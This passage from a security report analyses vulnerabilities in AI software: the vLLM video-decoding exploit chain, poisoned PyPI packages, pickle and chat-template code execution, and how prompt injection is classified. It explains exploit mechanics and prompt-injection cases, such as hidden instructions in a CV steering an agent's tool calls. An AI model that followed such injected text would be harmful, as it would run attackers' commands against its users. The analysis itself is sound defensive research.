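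Hubs also spread fixes. When the maintainers of Transformers released version 4.36.0, every dependent package that accepts newer versions could receive the fix the next time it was installed, with no work from its own developers. If 1,336 projects had each written their own loading code, each would have needed a separate fix.

The map includes only packages related to language models, so it leaves out nearly all the general-purpose software that these packages rely on. Hu and colleagues found that 85% of packages depend on at most one other, but that figure doesn't count this software. A map of packages, or a search for `import` statements, would also normally miss a library that somebody has compiled and copied into another package. In February 2026 the vLLM project disclosed a critical vulnerability that came from a library copied this way.

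### How a video could take over a server

vLLM can serve models that accept pictures and video as well as text. A user sends the address of a video, and the server downloads it and turns it into frames for the model. vLLM leaves the decoding to OpenCV, a library for processing images. OpenCV in turn leaves it to FFmpeg, a collection of audio and video decoders that is older than any of the AI software involved, and OpenCV's Python package includes a compiled copy of it. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* traces the vulnerability, CVE-2026-22778, through all three.

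The central mistake is in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also store the frames of a video. A colour picture in this format has one channel for brightness and two for colour. The eye is less sensitive to detail in colour than in brightness, so files often store the colour channels at lower resolution, and the decoder sets aside less memory for them. For example, if a frame measures 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each value takes one byte, and the colour channels have half the width and height, brightness needs 1,000,000 bytes and each colour channel needs 250,000.

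The file specifies which channel is which, and FFmpeg used this information without checking it against the sizes of the memory areas. A malicious file could therefore make the decoder write the brightness data into the space for a colour channel, where the last 750,000 bytes would not fit. Those bytes would overwrite whatever came next in memory. This is called a heap overflow, because the heap is the region where a program keeps its working data.

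The memory just past the overflowed buffer may include a function pointer, which stores the address of code the program will run. An attacker can control how far the overflow reaches by choosing the picture's dimensions. If they replace a function pointer with the address of a system function that executes commands, the server will run a command of their choice.

To do this, the attacker has to know that address. Operating systems make it hard to guess by placing code and data at random positions each time a program starts, a defence called address space layout randomization. The attacker could get around this defence with a second flaw. If a user sent a broken image, the Python imaging library PIL raised an error whose text included the memory address of an object on the heap, and vLLM passed this text back to the user. According to MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error*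 (2026), the official CVE record, the leak reduced the number of possibilities from 4 billion to about 8.

The record gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8. vLLM does not require a password by default, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) warns that an attacker could get in even if the operator had set an access key, because one route ran the request before checking the key. Servers without a video model were not affected. A company with a text-only chatbot had the faulty decoder installed, but its customers could not reach it. A scanner that checks only version numbers would have flagged both kinds of server. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

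Most of this chain can fairly be called inherited. The overflow is in FFmpeg and the overly detailed error message comes from PIL, while vLLM's own mistake was to expose that message to outsiders. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* states that the vLLM vulnerability depends on the FFmpeg flaw, CVE-2025-9951. The official record nevertheless files the whole chain under CWE-532, sensitive information in a log file. GitLab adds the category for heap overflows, but anyone counting weakness types from the official record would count the chain as a logging mistake, even though an attacker could use it to take over the machine.

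### Getting the repair to the server

MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) made the FFmpeg flaw public on 9 September 2025 and lists every version before 8.0 as affected. vLLM's advisory followed on 2 February 2026, 146 days later. Meanwhile, anyone who knew that vLLM contained OpenCV and that OpenCV contained FFmpeg could have worked out that a video server running vLLM was probably at risk.

vLLM's developers removed the addresses from error messages and moved to a newer version of OpenCV. This should have been the end of the matter, but a report on GitHub to the maintainers of OpenCV's Python packages shows that the new version, 4.13.0.92, still contained FFmpeg 5.1. OpenCV's build instructions had specified FFmpeg 8.0.1 since January. The person who reported the problem suspected that the build system had reused an old stored image, and counted 14 known vulnerabilities in the bundled copy.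 By the range in MITRE's record, version 5.1 still has the JPEG 2000 flaw, unless someone had separately added the repair to it. An operator could thus upgrade both vLLM and OpenCV, see the right version numbers, and perhaps still be running the old decoder.

Some projects leave out the decoder. Unstructured's *feat*, a change to a document-processing tool, replaces the standard OpenCV packages with a version built without FFmpeg, which removes all 14 vulnerabilities.

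vLLM has found this harder. In April 2026 a contributor, rdwj (2026), proposed in *Make opencv-python-headless an optional dependency* that only people who need video should have to install OpenCV. The newer OpenCV brings along an old copy of the encryption library OpenSSL, which crashes on servers set up to meet FIPS, a US government standard for encryption. Users of such servers had to choose between a critical vulnerability and a program that would not start, for the sake of a feature that most of them never used. vLLM had already tried a different video library, PyAV, but had made it optional again because of its licence. And deleting OpenCV from vLLM's own list was not enough, since a package from the AI company Mistral would have brought it back as a transitive dependency. The proposal was still open in late May.

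Other software has these difficulties too. In October 2025, Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) listed the same FFmpeg flaw as unfixed in several releases of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. The maintainers had decided that adapting the fix to three older releases would be too intrusive.

### Poisoned packages

FFmpeg's programmers made a mistake, but in other cases someone deliberately puts harmful code into a package and waits for people to install it. Few of these attacks appear in vulnerability counts, because most malicious packages never receive a CVE. In a single year, Black Duck issued 8,899 advisories for malicious packages that had no CVE equivalent.

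An early case in AI involved PyTorch's nightly builds, unfinished versions released daily for testing. They needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own download site. In December 2022 somebody registered the same name on PyPI. According to PyTorch's announcement, which SecurityWeek quoted, pip prefers the PyPI version when two sites offer a package of the same name, so it downloaded the stranger's package. That package ran a malicious program, and PyTorch told everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December to remove it immediately. The stable releases were unaffected. The project renamed its package and registered the new name on PyPI with a harmless placeholder.

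The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 went through a less obvious dependency. LiteLLM is a gateway that lets an application use hundreds of different language models. It often uses a separate access key for each provider, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists two poisoned versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. NHS Digital warned England's health service in an alert that these versions could steal secrets from a computer and install a way to remain on it.

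LiteLLM's maintainers believe that the attackers came in through Trivy, a tool that the project's build system used to scan for security problems. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, made the same connection on a security mailing list that day, while the attack on Trivy was still spreading. Trivy wouldn't appear in a configuration file for LiteLLM's users or in a search of its `import` statements, because the program doesn't need it to run. Yet whoever controlled the scanner could apparently get far enough into the build process to publish new versions of LiteLLM.

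Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, and *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's later account by Dholakia and Jaff, gives the same figure. NHS Digital puts the block at 13:38, three hours after the upload. The difference matters to anyone who installed LiteLLM at noon that day, for whom it is safer to assume the NHS time is correct.

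LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, was unaffected because its dependencies are fixed at exact versions, so it did not pick up the new release. The same practice left old research code with vulnerable packages. Fixing exact versions keeps out later malicious releases but also keeps out security fixes, while accepting a range of versions can let in both. Operators can get some of the benefits of each approach by fixing exact versions and updating them deliberately after a short delay, but they then need to know quickly when a new version repairs something urgent.

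### AI projects and commercial software

Commercial software also inherits many flaws. The codebases in Black Duck's latest audits contained a mean of 581 known vulnerabilities, up from 280 a year earlier, though the mean number of files also rose sharply. Of these codebases, 87% had at least one known vulnerability, compared with 75.8% of model repositories. But a commercial codebase has a mean of 1,180 open-source components, while a model's configuration file has 12 entries. If each of 1,180 components had a one-in-500 chance of being vulnerable, 91% of codebases would have at least one vulnerability.

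The doubling of the mean also exaggerates how much the typical codebase changed. The median number of flaws rose 32%, from 59 to 78, about as fast as the number of components. Black Duck counts a flaw again for every copy of the faulty component, and the mean number of distinct flaws rose less, from 154 to 237. The Linux kernel developers also began assigning their own CVE numbers, which added hundreds of CVEs to the count for any codebase that includes the kernel, even if its code hadn't changed.

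Black Duck's breakdown by industry is the fairest comparison because the same auditors used the same tools throughout. In the category that covers big data, AI and machine learning, 88% of codebases had at least one high- or critical-risk vulnerability, compared with 80% for business software, 88% for healthcare, 92% for finance and 48% for games and entertainment. The AI category's rate is somewhat higher than that of business software and similar to those of several older industries. However, the category is broad, and companies up for sale may not be typical of the teams that run vLLM.

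On the available evidence, AI projects look similar to other software in what they inherit, and I would not put much weight on the difference between 80% and 88%. The industry did have the highest rate of licence conflicts in Black Duck's data, with conflicts between components' licences in 78% of its codebases, compared with 68% overall. Black Duck blames complicated dependency trees and fast-changing frameworks. Licensing also affected what vLLM inherited. Because of PyAV's licence, vLLM kept OpenCV, and with it FFmpeg, even on servers whose models were never given video.

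## What published vulnerability records show about old and new kinds of flaw

The flaws that AI projects inherit from FFmpeg or Django are almost certain to be ordinary ones, because those programs have little to do with AI. If AI software has weaknesses of its own, they are more likely to be in the code that AI developers write themselves. Published vulnerability records can be used to check this, because most include a CWE entry that identifies the type of mistake.

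### Frameworks: memory and arithmetic

The early studies covered numerical libraries and deep learning frameworks. In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues searched the change histories of seven libraries, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and NumPy, as they stood in September 2021. They used keywords to find 5,609 changes that might have fixed a vulnerability, then checked these by hand and kept 683.

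Memory mistakes, such as forgetting to release memory, made up 33% of the total, numeric mistakes 28.9%, and buffer overflows and similar errors 14%. This mix fits libraries that mostly multiply large arrays in C and C++. For example, the largest number a signed 32-bit integer can hold is 2,147,483,647. If a program uses one to count the cells of a 50,000 by 50,000 array, the answer, 2.5 billion, doesn't fit, and the program gets −1,794,967,296 instead. It may then set aside the wrong amount of memory and crash or overwrite other data.

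None of these types was new. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues compared their results with an older study of conventional software and found that memory leaks ranked first in both. Integer overflow was more prominent in the machine learning libraries.

They also applied the word "vulnerability" broadly. About a fifth of the 683 were memory leaks, and some were calculations that lost precision. Under the CVE Program's rules, many of these would probably count as ordinary bugs unless an outsider could use them to do harm. The data include only 36 CVE numbers, all for TensorFlow.

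### Engines and agents: injection and unsafe files

By 2025, much of the attention had moved to inference engines and agents, programs in which a model plans steps and calls tools. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisory database for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain", "vllm" and "mcp" (Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools). The search covered January 2025 to January 2026 and returned 295 advisories affecting 133 packages.

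The researchers then sorted the packages by hand. They judged that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, exist mainly to run or direct language models. Another 16, with 34 advisories, are packages such as the database Milvus that often appear in AI systems but work without them. The last 33, with 35 advisories, have little to do with language models. One is Wasmtime, which runs compiled programs in a sandbox.

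The most common weakness types across all 295 advisories were these:

| Weakness type | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | Outside text becomes part of the program's code | 24 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) | Loading a file or message runs code hidden in it | 22 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | Outside text changes a command | 22 |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | The same, for operating system commands | 19 |
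| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Outside text runs as a script in another user's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A file name leads outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| Inefficient regular expression (CWE-1333) | A short text makes a pattern search take extremely long | 14 |
| Allocation without limits (CWE-770) | One user can claim as much memory as they like | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | Requests exhaust the machine | 11 |
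| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Outside text changes a database query | 11 |

The advisories list 99 types of flaw, and the most common type applies to at most 8% of the advisories. About two-thirds were rated high or critical in severity, and a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected them.

Memory and arithmetic mistakes have dropped out of the top ten, and five kinds of injection have replaced them. The newer software includes agent frameworks, which take text from users, web pages and models and pass it to databases, command lines and browsers, all of which can treat text as instructions. Most of the packages come from PyPI and npm, where developers write mainly in Python and JavaScript, which prevent most memory errors.

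But part of the contrast comes from the methods. The earlier researchers counted changes to code, while Shifat and colleagues counted advisories, and their example keywords include vLLM and LangChain but not TensorFlow or PyTorch. Memory flaws also still occur, such as the overflow that exposed vLLM's video servers, although the official vLLM record lists it as a logging mistake.

Shifat and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of new classes of implementation-level weakness specific to language models. The programmers made the same kinds of mistakes that programmers were already making in other software.

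### The same mistake in several projects

AI projects can also repeat one another's mistakes without copying any code. For *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 688 GitHub repositories of reusable AI software. Of these, 373 are for directing agents and 149 are for serving models. The field is growing fast. Developers created 142 of the repositories in 2024, 262 in 2025, and 148 in the first three months of 2026.

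The researchers also gathered 597 public records of vulnerabilities disclosed since January 2024. Many were duplicates, and the records came down to 251 vulnerabilities in 18 projects. For 232 of these, the public details explained how an attacker sets off the flaw. Dong and colleagues grouped them by the job the software was doing and the kind of mistake, and the strongest patterns across projects were the following:

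| Pattern | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access control | 13 | 4 |
| Server-side request forgery | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe deserialization when loading a model | 9 | 5 |

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gives a server a web address and the server fetches it. The server sits inside the company's network, so it may be able to reach pages that the attacker cannot. A chatbot that accepts pictures by web address routinely makes such fetches, which may be why this pattern appeared in the most projects.

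The same flaw appeared in different code in LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two programs for adjusting existing models. Both let a user enter the location of an adapter, a small file of extra weights. LLaMA-Factory passed the location straight to `torch.load`, which could run code hidden in the file. ms-swift put the location into a command that started another program, and that program called `torch.load`. A tool that traces only direct function calls would miss the ms-swift flaw, which Dong and colleagues found with InfraScope, their own search system. Variants can also occur within one project, as in the agent framework llama_index, which had more than 17 versions of the same SQL injection in its database modules.

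The four patterns cover 49 of the 232 vulnerabilities (21%), so they are a good place to start looking, but most of the vulnerabilities fall outside them. None of the patterns is specific to AI. Any website that fetches addresses for its users can be vulnerable to request forgery, and any busy server can run out of memory. But AI adds many young projects that do the same few jobs, so a flaw published in one project gives attackers a reason to try the others.

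The record covers only 18 projects. Most of the 688 repositories do not appear in it, but their absence is not good evidence that they are safe.

### How an attacker reaches the flaw

A CWE entry describes the mistake in the code but not how an attacker reaches it. For example, one advisory in Shifat and colleagues' collection concerns spacy-llm, a package that adds language models to a text-processing library. The advisory correctly classifies the flaw as code injection, but that label doesn't indicate that the attack goes through the templates the package uses to build prompts. GitHub's records also have no field for whether a language model is involved.

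To recover this information, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 of the 260 advisories that were clearly or possibly about language models. Two of them independently labelled each advisory with categories from a list of ten risks for language-model applications by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

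Supply chain risks, which come from external models, data, tools or dependencies, applied to 44 advisories. Excessive agency, in which a model has more permissions or autonomy than it should, applied to 20, and prompt injection to 18. Disclosure of sensitive information and unlimited consumption of resources each applied to 17, and unsafe handling of the model's output to 12.

The 44% for supply chain is the least informative of these figures. Every package in GitHub's database is a dependency for somebody, so a reader who applies the label loosely could give it to almost any advisory. All nine OS command injection cases in the sample received the label.

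Combinations of labels are more useful than single labels. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label, and seven had prompt injection, unsafe output handling and excessive agency together. In a typical case, the attacker's text influences the values that the model passes to a tool, and the tool puts them into a command without the program checking them. An operator who reads only "command injection" would not learn that an email from a stranger could trigger the flaw.

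The overlaps also allow a rough estimate of how often the model's behaviour matters. Adding the three categories and removing the double counting gives

18 + 12 + 20 − 10 − 10 − 8 + 7 = 29.

Of the 100 advisories, 29 involve prompt injection, unsafe output or excessive agency. In most of the other 71, the attacker probably doesn't need to influence the model. A server that lets anyone in without a password is vulnerable whether or not it holds a language model.

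### Could the records have revealed a new class?

Published records fit the conclusion that there are no new kinds of flaw, but they would look much the same if there were, because whoever files an advisory picks a type from an existing catalogue. If a flaw is unlike any before it, they choose the nearest match, and a researcher who later counts the types finds only familiar ones.

Prompt injections can be recorded as an older kind of flaw. In July 2024 MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue, added an example of prompt injection to its entry for command injection. In the same release it published a separate entry for unchecked AI output, *CWE-1426*, but advised filing most prompt injections under command injection. An analyst who followed this advice in 2025 added to the count for command injection, which is tied for second place in Shifat and colleagues' table.

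Prompt injection has had its own weakness type, CWE-1427, since November 2024, but the people who filed advisories seem to have used it little. Of the 18 prompt injections in the hand-labelled sample, five had the type for command injection and four had the type for cross-site scripting. At most three can have had CWE-1427, because it does not appear in the researchers' list of every pairing of risk and type that occurred at least four times.

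Flaws in shared memory would be just as hard to spot. If a wrong entry in a block table put one customer's text into another's answer, the record would probably classify the flaw as "exposure of sensitive information", a type much older than the KV cache.

A better test would be whether, for each advisory, the standard fix for that type of flaw would have prevented the attack. It would have for llama_index's SQL injections, but this is less clear for some prompt injections.

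The second half of the study has the opposite bias. OWASP drew up its categories for language-model applications, so sorting advisories into them will produce patterns that sound specific to language models. The sample also contains only GitHub advisories, so it provides little evidence about hosted products such as ChatGPT, whose flaws may never appear there.

### The catalogue's entries for generative AI

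MITRE has published three entries written for generative AI:

| Entry | Published | The mistake | Use in vulnerability records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1426 | July 2024 | The program does not properly check a generative model's output | Discouraged |
| CWE-1427 | November 2024 | The program builds prompts in a way that keeps the model from telling outside text from the developer's instructions | Allowed |
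| CWE-1434 | September 2025 | The model's settings produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs | Allowed |

CWE-1426 is a category for software that doesn't properly validate the output of generative AI. MITRE's working group on AI published it quickly so that people would have something to use, and warned that it might change. Few have used it. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page from a public vulnerability database, lists only three vulnerabilities in this category, one of them in GitHub Copilot and the editor Visual Studio Code.

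The third entry, MITRE's *CWE-1434*, is the least tested. Its example is a coding assistant with its temperature, which controls how random the output is, set too high. This makes the assistant more likely to recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under one of the invented names. MITRE knew of no clear example in the CVE records when it introduced the entry, and suggested that reports may describe the damage without mentioning the setting that led to it.

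In April 2026 MITRE gathered its AI-related weaknesses in *CWE VIEW*, which contains 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses. Four are specific to AI: the three above and an older one about images or sounds that an attacker alters to fool a recognition system. The other 13 are general weaknesses that often occur in AI products, including the six most common types in Shifat and colleagues' count. The view omits SQL injection and the resource exhaustion types, although resource exhaustion was the largest pattern that Dong and colleagues found across projects.

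Recent records suggest that companies have begun to use CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows an October 2026 record of a flaw in GitLab, a platform for developing software. A logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly cause commands to run as other users. GitLab filed the flaw under CWE-1427 alone.

A November 2026 record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* concerns Kiro Web, a hosted coding tool from Amazon's cloud division. An outsider could run commands in a customer's workspace if the agent repeated specially written content back to the user. Amazon filed the flaw under both OS command injection and CWE-1427. It arose in combination with particular models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, so the same code could be vulnerable or not depending on the model behind it. This loosely resembles a program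 that is vulnerable only with a certain version of a library, except that a developer can read the library's code to find out why, and nobody can do that with a model's weights.

### Old mistake, new repair problem

Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring took the view that AI is simply software in a 2023 article for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. MITRE cites the article and takes the same position, arguing that a weakness is insecure behaviour in a product, whether that behaviour comes from the design, the code, the configuration or what a model learned from data. MITRE adds that many reported AI vulnerabilities ultimately come from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

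MITRE compares many prompt injections to second-order SQL injection. In that attack, someone registers on a website under a name that contains a database command. The registration form handles the name safely and stores it. Later, another part of the program reads the name and pastes it into a query, because the programmer assumed that anything from the database was harmless. With a language model, the attacker's text passes through the model's output, which the programmer has likewise trusted even though a stranger could influence it.

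This argument is strong and also useful in practice. If an unprotected tool is an ordinary flaw, the usual remedies apply, and a vendor can't excuse it by saying that AI is poorly understood.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre sees some common ground between the two flaws named in the title of its article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C, who wrote the article, describing SQL injection as one case of a recurring problem, the incorrect handling of data and instructions. Cross-site scripting is another case. David C notes that people first reported prompt injection as a form of command execution, but argues that the underlying problem is more fundamental because current models, unlike databases, enforce no boundary between data and instructions.

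MITRE's examples support both sides. In *CWE-1427*, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries whose numbers the user supplies. An attacker types a number followed by an instruction to write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate, and the chatbot writes it. The fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. This works as well as any fix for SQL injection, but only because valid input has such a simple form. No such rule could separate CVs that contain hidden instructions from those that don't.

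In the second example, an agent that tells jokes has a secret code in its instructions and reveals it when a user asks. MITRE first suggests adding a sentence that tells the model to refuse, a kind of defence that a database programmer would consider weak. MITRE concedes that confirming this has removed the danger requires thorough testing and continuous monitoring, because the model's answers vary. It then suggests keeping secrets out of the instructions.

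Much of the disagreement is therefore about what makes a weakness "new". Prompt injection is old if judged by the programmer's mistake, but if judged by whether the known repair works, the answer depends on what the attacker wants. For example, a hidden line in a CV might make a model pass a malicious file name to a command line. The programmer can prevent the damage in the traditional way, by keeping the file name separate from the command, even if the model follows the hidden instruction. But if the hidden line makes the model send a well-formed email to the wrong person, the programmer has nothing malformed to filter out and can only restrict what the model may send and to whom.

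Restricting permissions is also an old remedy. MITRE now lists "excessive agency" as another name for CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. But restricting permissions limits the damage without removing the confusion, and this is the only point on which the sources make a good case for a new class of flaw. Flaws in this class may also be hard to count, because MITRE warns that CWE-1427 may be the wrong type for text from untrustworthy third parties, such as the hidden line in the CV.

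### Why totals of AI CVEs rise

Articles about AI security often cite a rising number of "AI CVEs". Leaving aside wrongly included records, such a total is the product of several quantities:

The number of AI CVEs counted is the number of flaws in the software multiplied by the share that people find, the share of those that receive a CVE, and the share of those CVEs that a search identifies as AI-related.

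Only the number of flaws reflects the quality of the software. If that number stayed the same and each of the three shares rose from 20% to 30%, the total would still grow by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4.

TensorFlow shows how much vulnerability counts depend on reporting. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024; not the Lai at CISA) report that TensorFlow had 34 official vulnerabilities in 2020, 243 in 2021 and 407 by 10 January 2023, and they call the growth exponential. These numbers appear to be running totals. If so, TensorFlow gained about 209 in 2021 and 164 in 2022, so the yearly number was already falling.

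TensorFlow was also the only one of the five frameworks in the study to publish security advisories within the project. It accounts for 407 of the 443 official CVEs, or 92%. PyTorch had none in Shiri Harzevili and colleagues' data, but they found 75 vulnerabilities by reading changes to its code. A company that chose PyTorch in 2021 because it had no CVEs would have been misled by the lack of disclosure.

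Vulnerability counts depend on definitions as much as on reporting. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues counted 250 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow up to September 2021. Lai and colleagues counted 2,154 up to January 2023, out of 3,049 in all five frameworks. Sixteen months of development can hardly explain a ninefold difference. Both groups searched the project's history for keywords and checked the results by hand, so small differences in either step could change the total greatly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability more broadly, as any weakness in a language-model system that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. They include fairness among the things a system should protect, so a biased answer might qualify, though it would not normally receive a CVE.

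It is also hard to tell which records concern AI. Shifat and colleagues had to rely on keywords, and 12% of the advisories they found were about packages with little connection to language models. Keyword searches can also miss relevant flaws, since a record about FFmpeg's image decoder, for example, would not normally mention language models. Adding a popular term such as "agent" to the list raises the count of AI vulnerabilities even if the flaws themselves haven't changed. Duplicate records can inflate the total too. Counting Dong and colleagues' 597 records would have given more than twice the 251 vulnerabilities they describe.

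Some of the growth is surely real, because developers are writing far more AI software than they did in 2023, and more software usually means more flaws. A fair comparison over time would follow the same projects under the same definition and reporting rules. Even then, TensorFlow's smaller number in 2022 could mean that its developers had fixed most of the easy-to-find flaws, or that fewer people were looking.

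## Case reports: how a model file, a request or a prompt can run code

Individual advisories are more informative than vulnerability counts, which give a memory leak the same weight as a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole server. The better advisories describe what the attacker sends, which code handles it and what goes wrong. There are working examples of attackers publishing a model file for someone to load, sending a request to a server, and leaving text where a model with tools will read it.

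### Model files that contain instructions

PyTorch's traditional model files use pickle, and a pickle file is closer to a program than to a table of numbers. It lists instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order. In simplified form, the instructions for the date 5 December 2026 are:

1. Find the function `date` in the module `datetime`.
2. Take the numbers 2026, 12 and 5.
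3. Call the function with those numbers.

This works for almost any kind of object, which is why Python programmers like it. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and the loader will call one that deletes files or starts another program just as it calls `date`. The call happens during loading, so inspecting the finished object is too late to prevent it. The Python documentation's *pickle* page warns against unpickling data from untrusted sources.

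People who download models from strangers can't easily follow that advice. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions. A header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the raw numbers follow. The loader can also check that the header is consistent. For example, an array of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader can reject a file that gives any other length. According to Pyrastra's blog post *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*, Hugging Face's main libraries already use safetensors by default, though old scripts that load pickle files still work.

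With PyTorch's `weights_only` setting on, PyTorch still reads pickle files but uses its own restricted loader, which accepts only a short list of functions needed to rebuild weights. For years the setting was off by default. *BC-Breaking Change*, a PyTorch notice from November 2024, announced that it would be on by default from version 2.6. Because the change would break some existing programs, the developers had been warning users since version 2.4.

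### Two ways past the restriction

CVE-2025-32434, the critical PyTorch flaw from April 2025, let a malicious file run commands even when `weights_only` was on. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, points out in GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025) that people used the setting because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe.

The advisory does not explain how the attack worked, but a thread on PyTorch's developer forum links the flaw to a change in how `torch.load` handles TorchScript, a second PyTorch format that stores a model's program together with its weights. Before the change, `torch.load` could pass a TorchScript file to another function, `torch.jit.load`, where the restriction on pickle apparently did not apply. The change blocks this path whenever `weights_only` is on.

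The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was in the restricted loader itself. GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes two missing checks. Pickle has an instruction that adds an entry to a dictionary, a Python object that pairs names with values, and the loader didn't check that the object being changed was a dictionary. It also didn't check that the number of elements a file declared for an array matched the amount of data supplied. If a file declares a million four-byte numbers but contains only 4,000 bytes, code that relies on the declared number may read or write almost 4 megabytes beyond the end of the data.

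Either mistake could corrupt memory and potentially let an attacker run code, even if the file never called a forbidden function. A list of permitted functions doesn't protect against errors in the code that handles permitted input. PyTorch fixed both mistakes in version 2.10.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 2.6.0, which had fixed the first flaw, as vulnerable to the second.

The published records for these flaws are less reliable than they look. The severity score for the first flaw assumes that no user has to do anything, while the score for the second assumes that a user must take part, although somebody has to load the file in both cases. GitHub's record of the second flaw also lists the affected package as `pytorch`, with versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2, but the library's package on PyPI is called `torch`, as GitHub's record of the first flaw correctly states. A scanner that relied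 only on the second flaw's record would miss almost every affected installation.

### Templates that travel with the weights

A model file can contain code even if it doesn't use pickle. Software that runs a chat model formats each conversation in the layout used during training, with particular markers before each speaker's words. The model's developers usually supply this layout as a chat template written in Jinja2, a small language that web programmers use to fill in pages. GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, stores the template in the model file.

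Jinja2 templates can contain loops and conditions, and can look up properties of Python objects. An unrestricted template can follow these properties from a harmless object to its type, and from there to functions that run commands. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that blocks such lookups, but the programmer has to choose it.

SGLang's programmers had not chosen it for the part of the engine that handles reranking, in which a model sorts documents by their relevance to a query. In April 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, published the resulting flaw as CVE-2026-5760. An attack goes as follows:

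1. The attacker puts a malicious template into a GGUF file, along with a phrase that makes SGLang take the faulty path, and publishes the model.
2. An operator downloads the model and loads it into SGLang.
3. Someone sends a reranking request.
4. SGLang renders the template to prepare the request, and the attacker's Python code runs with the server's privileges.

The person in step 3 may be a customer sending an ordinary query, so a filter on incoming requests would find nothing to block. CERT/CC recommends rendering the templates in Jinja2's sandboxed mode, which would take very little new code.

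The same mistake had occurred two years earlier in llama_cpp_python, a package for running GGUF models from Python. That flaw, CVE-2024-34359, also let a template from a model file run code because the package rendered it without a sandbox. A less similar flaw in vLLM, CVE-2025-61620, involved templates that users sent with their requests, and the recorded harm was a server running out of memory or processor time. All three projects treated templates from outside sources as formatting, although templates are programs.

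Switching to safetensors would not have prevented this, because models in that format normally keep the template in a separate text file, and a program without a sandbox would presumably run that template too.

### A request that writes outside its array

An operator can choose whose models to load, but a public server has to accept requests from strangers. Most requests contain text, which the engine turns into tokens and then into embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model's layers work on. vLLM can also accept embeddings directly. The client puts them in a PyTorch file, encodes the file as text and includes it in the request. vLLM opens the file with `torch.load`, so such a request exposes the server to some of the same dangers as a stranger's model file.

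GitHub's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) describes the flaw behind CVE-2025-62164. vLLM turned on `weights_only` and checked that the file contained a tensor (PyTorch's word for an array of numbers) of one of three permitted types, but it did not check the positions inside a sparse tensor.

A sparse tensor saves space by storing only the nonzero values and their positions. A function called `to_dense` later writes them into a full-length array. Suppose the sender declares a length of 1,000 four-byte numbers but lists a value for position 5,000, counting from zero. `to_dense` sets aside 4,000 bytes and then writes the value 20,000 bytes from the start, overwriting whatever is stored 16,000 bytes past the end of the array.

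PyTorch can check for impossible positions, but from version 2.8.0 this check was off by default, and vLLM didn't turn it on. The change of default contributed to a flaw in vLLM that anyone with access to the affected part of the server could exploit. The flaw was present from vLLM version 0.10.2 until the release of 0.11.1.

That release did not end the matter, because it only turned the feature off by default. GitLab's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026) notes that operators who turned the feature on could still suffer crashes. vLLM's later code asks PyTorch to check the positions, but the check is a single switch for the whole process. vLLM may open several embeddings from one request at the same time, and each of them saves the switch's setting, turns it on and afterwards restores the old setting. NixOS's *vLLM*, an entry in a Linux project's security tracker,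 explains that these steps can interfere with one another. For example:

| Step | First embedding | Second embedding | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves "off" and turns the check on | Has not started | On |
| 2 | Is still loading | Saves "on" and leaves the check on | On |
| 3 | Finishes and restores "off" | Is still loading | Off |
| 4 | Has finished | Reaches `to_dense` unchecked | Off |

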